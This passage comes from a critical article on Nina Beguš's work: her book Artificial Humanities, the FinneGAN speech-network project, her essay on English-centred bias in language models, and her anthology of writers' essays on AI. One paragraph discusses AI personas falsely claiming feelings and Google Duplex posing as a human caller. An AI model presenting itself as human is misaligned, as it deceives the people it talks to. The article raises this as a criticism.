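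Several of the stories she discusses are about machines replacing authors. In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), an inventor builds a fiction-writing machine, blackmails famous authors into licensing their names and captures half the English book market. In a 2018 story by the Slovenian writer Andrej Tomažin, a literary prize committee realises that it might give its award to a computer. Beguš thinks the idea that human creativity will lose its value is a dystopian fear spread largely by fiction. She expects writers and machines to collaborate.

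To show what good collaboration requires, Beguš compares two works from 2020. The novelist Daniel Kehlmann wanted a humanlike writing partner and was disappointed by a program called CTRL. K Allado-McDowell explored the nonhuman qualities of GPT-3's language and wrote the book *Pharmako-AI* with it. Beguš attributes the different results to the writers' expectations. However, GPT-3 was a far more powerful model than CTRL, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the writers' attitudes and how much from the quality of the programs.

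### Value alignment and personas

Value alignment means training a model to behave in line with human values. Developers often do this by asking people to rate the model's answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Beguš sees alignment as an ethical measure, but one that makes models more predictable and so less interesting for creative writing. Later findings by Li and colleagues on post-training are consistent with this view.

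She also doubted how much alignment could achieve. When Napkin Poetry Review asked whether AI writing might move society away from sexist and racist language, she replied that even cleaning up the AI's own language would take a "colossal and intentional effort". She raised another problem, how to fit human morals to a nonhuman agent, and she thinks engineers and humanities scholars can solve it only together.

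In the same interview she asked why AI should be "a persona, masking itself as something that it is not". This objection is in some tension with alignment, because people who rate a model's answers reward its manner as well as its values, and a model that is always polite and eager to help already seems to have a character. But a model can be polite without claiming to have a childhood or feelings, so developers could address the most serious part of her objection by stopping such false claims. In 2018 Google's Duplex booked a hair appointment in a voice that sounded human, and after a backlash the company promised to add a disclosure. A disclosure addresses the deception but doesn't change the voice, so it is probably less than Beguš wants.

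### A programme for engineers and literary scholars

The book's conclusion is called "A Program for Artificial Humanities", and Beguš describes the main parts of the programme in her introduction. She argues that literary scholars should learn the basics of how AI works and present their knowledge in a form engineers can use. The two groups should then agree on common goals and experiment together. Universities should teach students of every subject to question new technologies. For language models, Beguš wants engineers and humanities scholars to develop benchmarks together, and she proposes literary writing as a model for developing and applying these systems.

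She told Nautilus that halting AI development is not a real economic or geopolitical possibility, which gives her a practical reason to prefer collaboration to outright opposition. She also suggested considering a problem with AI first for an individual, then for a small group or community, and finally for society as a whole. An AI companion might comfort one lonely person, for example, and still be harmful if millions of people came to prefer such companions to each other.

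Her discussion of accent software shows how the approach could help a design team. In 2021 three former Stanford students created Sanas, software meant mainly for call centres that softens a speaker's foreign accent in real time. Beguš compares it with Higgins's lessons. Eliza's training changes her permanently, and she can no longer speak as she used to, whereas a call-centre worker keeps their own accent and can switch the software off. However, an employer can make staff use it. The comparison raises the practical question of whether designers should give control of the switch to the worker or the employer. A labour lawyer might have asked the same question without reading Shaw, but the play makes the loss of an accent easier to appreciate.

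Her third chapter has a stronger example of fiction helping a technical field. Doctors drew on characters from Alexandre Dumas and Émile Zola when they first described locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is conscious but almost completely paralysed. The novelists had portrayed the condition before medicine had a good description of it. But doctors made the connection, so the case supports teaching literature to medical students more directly than it supports adding literary scholars to research teams.

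Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle to the programme than ignorance. Beguš points out that companies choose between metaphors for AI because the metaphor changes how people use the product. A scholar on the design team can explain where the idea of a flirtatious assistant comes from, but the company may keep the assistant anyway if it sells.

### Reviews

The book won the Artificiality Institute's 2025 book award, and several academic journals reviewed it. Nana Ariel of Tel Aviv University, writing in *AI & Society* in May 2026, called it the most sustained and rigorous account so far of how humanistic knowledge shapes the imagination and design of AI. Ariel was particularly impressed by the idea that literature is a precondition of AI. Ling Zi, in *Configurations*, praised Beguš for treating cultural narratives as "infrastructural determinants of technical design", and S. Casey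 recommended the book in *Choice*.

James E. Dobson wrote in *Critical AI* that many critics have already disputed the idea of a humanlike machine intelligence. He thought the book stood out for how strongly Beguš argues that fiction warns of the disappointments and disasters that follow from this idea. The University of Michigan Press page quotes only short, favourable extracts from Zi, Casey and Dobson, so it leaves out any reservations they had.

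Ariel and Zi both praise the strong version of Beguš's thesis, in which stories determine what engineers build. This version has the least evidence. Dobson's reading is easier to support, because a story can be a useful warning even if no engineer has read it.

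## Neural networks, world literature and an anthology, 2026

*Artificial Humanities* ends with a call for engineers and literary scholars to experiment together, and Beguš's next large project was a collaboration of that kind. She created *Latent Spacecraft* with the artists' collective Metahaven and Gašper Beguš, a linguist who directs Berkeley's Speech and Computation Lab. *Latent Spacecraft* compares neural networks that produce speech with the human brain and with James Joyce's novel *Finnegans Wake* (1939). *Antikythera*, a peer-reviewed journal on the philosophy of computation, published it in March 2026 as an essay with two models that readers can operate online.

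In *Interview with Nina Beguš on Finnegans Wake in AI* (2026), a podcast by the theatre company One Little Goat, Nina Beguš explains that Gašper Beguš built the models in his laboratory. Thomas Lu helped train them, and Metahaven and Riccardo Petrini visualised them. Antikythera's *The Next Earth*, a text on an exhibition version of the project, also credits Gašper Beguš with the main model. Nina Beguš's contribution is less clear, though the readings of Joyce and Shaw belong to her field. She told Harvard Griffin GSAS that one of her motives was to bring Gašper Beguš's research to people in the humanities and the arts.

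### How the networks learn to speak

Networks trained on images or sounds represent their data as lists of numbers, as language models do. Each list is a point in the model's latent space, which may have thousands of dimensions. Beguš thinks this space deserves more attention because it shapes what a model can produce, while the public sees only the output. She compares it to the framework Gustave Eiffel designed to hold up the Statue of Liberty from the inside, which was never meant to be looked at.

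The models in *Latent Spacecraft* are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into a sound wave, which at first is only noise. The discriminator receives these sounds along with real recordings and scores how real each one seems. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better, and adjusts the generator to make sounds that score more like the recordings. The generator never receives a recording, only feedback from the discriminator, but over thousands of rounds its noise turns into babble and then into words.

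Gašper Beguš's version, called fiwGAN, adds a third network. Part of the generator's input is now a code of zeros and ones, and the third network, Q, has to recover that code from the sound alone. The generator therefore needs to make sounds that differ reliably from one code to the next, and it can do so by giving each code its own word. Nobody tells it which code belongs to which word. Training optimises a single quantity:

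V(D, G) − λI(G, Q)

Here V is the gap between the discriminator's average scores for real and generated sounds, I measures how well Q recovers the code, and λ sets how much weight I gets. The discriminator D pushes the total up, while the generator G and Q push it down. The generator can lower the total by producing more realistic sounds or by making its code easier to recover.

In a GAN, "latent space" usually means the space of the generator's input numbers. Beguš and colleagues also use the term for the layers inside the network, for activity in the brain and for the language of a novel. Used this broadly, it means little more than a hidden structure, which makes networks, brains and novels easier to compare but the comparison harder to test.

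### Eight words

In a 2021 experiment, Gašper Beguš trained a fiwGAN on about 600 recordings each of eight English words: ask, carry, dark, greasy, like, suit, water and year. The network's first new word was "start". It later produced "carrot", "dust" and "watery", as well as words that don't exist in English but could, such as "sart" and "greachy". Beguš and colleagues call this "imagitation", a blend of imitation and imagination.

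Nina Beguš told One Little Goat that the networks "figured out the whole phonology of the English language" from these eight words. Phonology is a language's system of sounds and the rules for combining them, and eight words cannot supply all of it. English has 24 consonants by the usual count, and these words contain at most ten, with no m, n, p, b, f, v or h. *Latent Spacecraft* makes the more careful claim that the network acquired enough phonology to produce new words.

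The network could have produced even "start" by joining pieces of sound, without learning a rule about which combinations English allows. "Suit" contains an s and a t, and "dark" contains "dar". English speakers pronounce a t after s without the usual puff of air, so it sounds much like a d, and a listener would probably hear s, "dar" and t run together as "start". The output is still new, since none of the eight words begins with "st".

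Comparing the GAN with a program that splices fragments of the eight words at random would help decide between these explanations. Listeners who did not know the source of each recording could write down what they heard. If the GAN produced possible English words far more often than the program, it would have learned something about how English sounds combine. The comparison would also show how often the GAN fails to produce a possible word. Beguš told Harvard Griffin GSAS that the networks do not produce implausible words, but *Latent Spacecraft* mentions "much less distinguishable noisy speech" among the outputs.

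### The comparison with children

Beguš calls the networks "artificial babies" and says they learn human speech much as people do. *Latent Spacecraft* supports this with results from Gašper Beguš's earlier technical papers. One concerns the puff of air that English speakers add to the p in "pit" but not in "spit". Children sometimes add it to both, and GANs make the same mistake.

In another experiment, Gašper Beguš, Lu and Zili Wang trained a network only on single words, and it began to join them, producing sequences such as "suit greasy" and "box under water". They saw this in several replications and in networks with a changed design. They could also cause it by giving the generator negative input values. A negative input multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive signal, which Beguš and colleagues compare to disinhibition in the brain, where one neuron suppresses another that would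 have suppressed a third. The intervention is good evidence of how the network joins words. Calling the result rudimentary syntax is a stronger claim, because in syntax word order affects meaning, and the network has no meanings for "box" or "under".

The comparison with the brain rests on a study by Gašper Beguš, Alan Zhou and Christina Zhao. The brainstem's electrical response to a spoken syllable looked very similar to activity in the network's intermediate layers. For the syllable "ba", the match was with the second layer of the discriminator, the part that receives recordings rather than the part that learns to produce speech. Because brainstem signals follow the sound wave closely, some resemblance is expected in the early layers of any network that takes in raw audio, and it is little evidence of how either system learned.

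GANs also differ greatly from children. A child hears the speech she imitates, but the generator does not. One can answer that the child corresponds to the whole system, with the discriminator as the ear and the generator as the mouth. Even then, the feedback is unlike anything a parent gives, because after each round the training procedure calculates how every connection in the generator should change. Children also use words to ask for things and refer to them, while the network has only an arbitrary code. Researchers have found that GANs also encode information in the silences between words, a feature English lacks. This apparently helps the networks exchange messages and may solve the training problem.

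The results support the narrower claim that a network with no built-in rules of grammar can make some of the errors children make and pass through some of the same stages. Those errors and stages therefore do not by themselves prove that people are born with a special mechanism for language. To show that children learn in the same way as a network, researchers would need to compare the order and frequency of errors in children's recorded speech with those of a network throughout its training.

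### FinneGAN

Joyce wrote *Finnegans Wake* in an English full of puns, borrowings from more than fifty languages, and invented words such as "passencore" and "venissoon". Beguš and colleagues measured how unpredictable this language is by compressing the text file. It shrank to 46% of its original size, compared with about 40% for Joyce's *Ulysses* and 35% for a more typical English book. This confirms that the novel repeats itself less than ordinary prose, though a text that mixes languages would probably compress badly whatever its author intended.

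The essay's main literary claim is that Joyce inadvertently narrated the latent space of language, the stage before words settle into their accepted forms. The analogy is suggestive as criticism, since Joyce told his publisher that part of life could not be conveyed in "wideawake language", but the experiments do not test it. A first test could check whether a language model places Joyce's blends between the words he combined, for example "venissoon" between "venison" and "soon".

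To explore the comparison, the team trained a fiwGAN, which they named FinneGAN, on audio of the whole novel cut into four-second pieces. A list of 100 numbers determines each new utterance. Online, visitors can move up through the network's layers and hear noise gradually become more like speech. The team produces these sounds by averaging the activity in each layer, so this is a good way to let people without technical training hear a network at work.

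Beguš says that FinneGAN knows only the world of *Finnegans Wake*. However, its training audio came from an ElevenLabs speech synthesiser, because the team wanted to avoid copyright problems with actors' recordings. FinneGAN therefore learned a commercial program's pronunciation of Joyce's invented words, which may be quite different from an Irish reader's.

What visitors read also depends on another commercial program, OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. It transcribed one utterance as "Right, we inhabit a locked hole, but can we use it?" Beguš hears "holee" rather than "hole", and Adam Seelig, who interviewed her for One Little Goat, hears "rise" rather than "right". Whisper rendered another utterance as nonsense about a "Motsunoshi Station" and lettuce, while a different OpenAI transcriber turned the same sound into an Irish sentence about pig farmers. A third transcript mentions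 Abu Dhabi. Beguš acknowledges that the transcriber is often wrong and compares it to an adult trying to understand a small child. The transcripts are poor evidence of what FinneGAN has learned, because a program built to recognize words will often produce them from noise.

Beguš also told Harvard Griffin GSAS that large language models are mostly imitation, whereas GANs are "very much about imagination". Four months later she told One Little Goat that the team had also trained a large language model on *Finnegans Wake*, and that the model was really good at inventing words, such as "castank". If so, the ability to invent plausible words does not distinguish GANs from large language models.

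The project is a useful test of artificial humanities because it put a literary scholar and an engineer on the same team. Reading Joyce gave the team a reason to build a new model and a way to explain the old ones, but it did not lead to the main technical findings, which date from 2020 to 2023, before FinneGAN.

### "World Wide Models"

In July 2026 Beguš turned from speech to large language models and from English to other languages. In *World Wide Models*, an essay due to appear in the journal *MFS Modern Fiction Studies* in 2027, Beguš (2026) describes these models as a cultural encounter that is "massive, automated, and monolingual". Although the models can write in dozens of languages, her term "structural monolingualism" suggests a bias towards one language in how they process text, which would persist even if English made up less of their training data.

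Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, found a bias towards English by analysing text that openly available models generate. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) reviews research in which models trained mainly on English leaned towards Western, and especially American, values even when writing in other languages. But an excess of English data could explain both findings, so neither shows that the bias is structural.

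Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into short pieces called tokens, and a language that needs more tokens costs more to use. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, researchers trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages. Even with the amount and content of the training data held constant, some languages needed more tokens than others to express the same content. Equal training data is therefore not enough to treat languages equally, although this does not show that English in particular benefits.

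An example from Slovenian grammar, not taken from Beguš's essay, shows what translation can lose. Slovenian has separate verb forms for two people and for three or more. If a woman at a crowded party turns to her friends and says "Greva domov", the verb shows that exactly two people are leaving, so she must be speaking to one friend in particular. The natural English translation, "Let's go home", leaves that out. A model translating the English back into Slovenian has to choose between "greva" and "gremo", the form for three or more, and choosing "gremo" would wrongly include the rest of the group. A translator could write "Let's go home, just the two of us", but that spells out what Slovenian conveys with an ordinary verb ending and makes her sound more insistent.

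This fits the definition in *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026), under which a passage is untranslatable when no single translation can keep every aspect of its meaning. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) describe a similar problem inside language models. They represent a concept as a cloud of points in latent space, one for each context in which people use it. For some concepts, they argue, no mapping from one language to another can preserve both the cloud's centre and its relations to neighbouring concepts. They found that translation failures depended on a language's family and how much data it had, but not on its script, which suggests that both the structure of a language and the supply of text matter.

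Beguš proposes tools from literary studies, including comparative reading, translation and the study of world literature, which follows works as they travel beyond their first language. She wants to apply the study of world literature to AI through "macrostructure, circulation, and untranslatability". Circulation raises the practical question for developers of whether a model was trained on a Slovenian novel in the original, in English translation or only as a plot summary. Macrostructure, the large-scale shape of a text, matters because correct local details can hide a borrowed plot, as in the AI-written children's stories that Bhatt and colleagues studied. Someone who read the stories for several countries side by side would notice the borrowed plot, but a test that checked one sentence at a time would not detect it.

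Engineers have already begun some of this work. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests translation with passages from novels, but uses another language model to grade the results. A grading model that shares the bias might miss it, so human translators could clearly help here. Prompting a model in another language does not reliably fix the problem. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) cites one study in which multilingual prompts made answers more varied and another in which using the local language sometimes reduced cultural accuracy.

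To find out whether monolingualism is structural, researchers could train one model on equal amounts of comparable English and Slovenian text. If it still handled English better, or used the wrong grammatical number in Slovenian stories, the amount of data could not be the reason.

### "First Encounters with AI"

Beguš also asked writers what they thought of these models. In November 2026 the University of Michigan Press published *First Encounters with AI*, which she edited. It contains her introduction and fifteen essays by sixteen contributors. The contributors include the science-fiction writers Ted Chiang, Ken Liu and Qiufan Chen, the novelists Sheila Heti and Jasmin B. Frelih, and the poets Allison Parrish, Sasha Stiles and Annelyse Gelman. The others are James Yu, Hannes Bajohr, Joseph Dumit, Gerardo Con Diaz, Iain S. Thomas, Nicholas Nardini, Katy Ilonka Gero and Alex Saum-Pascual.

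Frelih and Bajohr differ over how much meaning language can carry on its own. In the essay "About Life", which *Latent Spacecraft* quotes, Frelih argues that *Finnegans Wake* discards the social side of language and samples "the reality of language itself", and that a reader who learned to hear it properly might even read "the meaning of things inscribed in nature". Bajohr is more sceptical. In a 2024 article that *Latent Spacecraft* also quotes, he wrote that AI-generated stories hold together from sentence to sentence but lack a deeper coherence. He compared hoping that the first kind of coherence will produce the second to hoping to get meaning from syntax alone. The tidy plots in Russell and colleagues' study suggest that his description of the stories is somewhat dated, but his doubt about meaning does not depend on it.

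In his contribution, "Why AI Won't Make Art Easy to Make", Chiang considers the question from the writer's side. He argued in a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker* that art results from a large number of choices and that someone who types a short prompt makes very few. His argument applies well to the two-sentence prompts in Beguš's storytelling experiment, but less well to a writer who rejects and revises hundreds of outputs. It also conflicts with Beguš's view that critics should not judge machine writing by human standards, because Chiang judges art by how much a person has decided.

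In an endorsement on the publisher's page, the literary scholar Aarthi Vadde praises the anthology for avoiding polemic and says its writers have used the technology or know its history well. Choosing such writers probably makes the essays better informed, but it may leave out people who refuse to use AI. *Making a Literary Future with Artificial Intelligence* (Carrera, Gero and colleagues, 2026) describes a swift backlash among writers, including an open letter in June 2025 against publishing AI-generated works. The anthology is therefore a better guide to the views of writers interested in AI than to those of writers in general.

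### Models built by universities

Beguš, who founded the consultancy InterpretAI, told Harvard Griffin GSAS that society is making "a major mistake" by leaving the development of AI almost entirely to companies. She objects that the market has settled on one form of AI and that companies and researchers want different things from a model. A company may discard an error because it needs a working product, while a linguist may find the same error the most interesting result. She thinks universities, which exist to produce knowledge, should build their own models.

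The speech GANs show that this is possible for some kinds of research. They are small enough for an academic laboratory to train and examine, and Gašper Beguš has used the same approach to study whale communication. The problem in "World Wide Models" is much harder to solve on a university budget. Takase and Honda found that training an existing model further on another language has no cost advantage over starting from scratch. Universities that wanted a large model less centred on English would probably have to share the expense or find public money.

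FinneGAN was also only partly independent of AI companies. It came from a university laboratory, but it was trained on audio from ElevenLabs, and visitors read its words through OpenAI's software.
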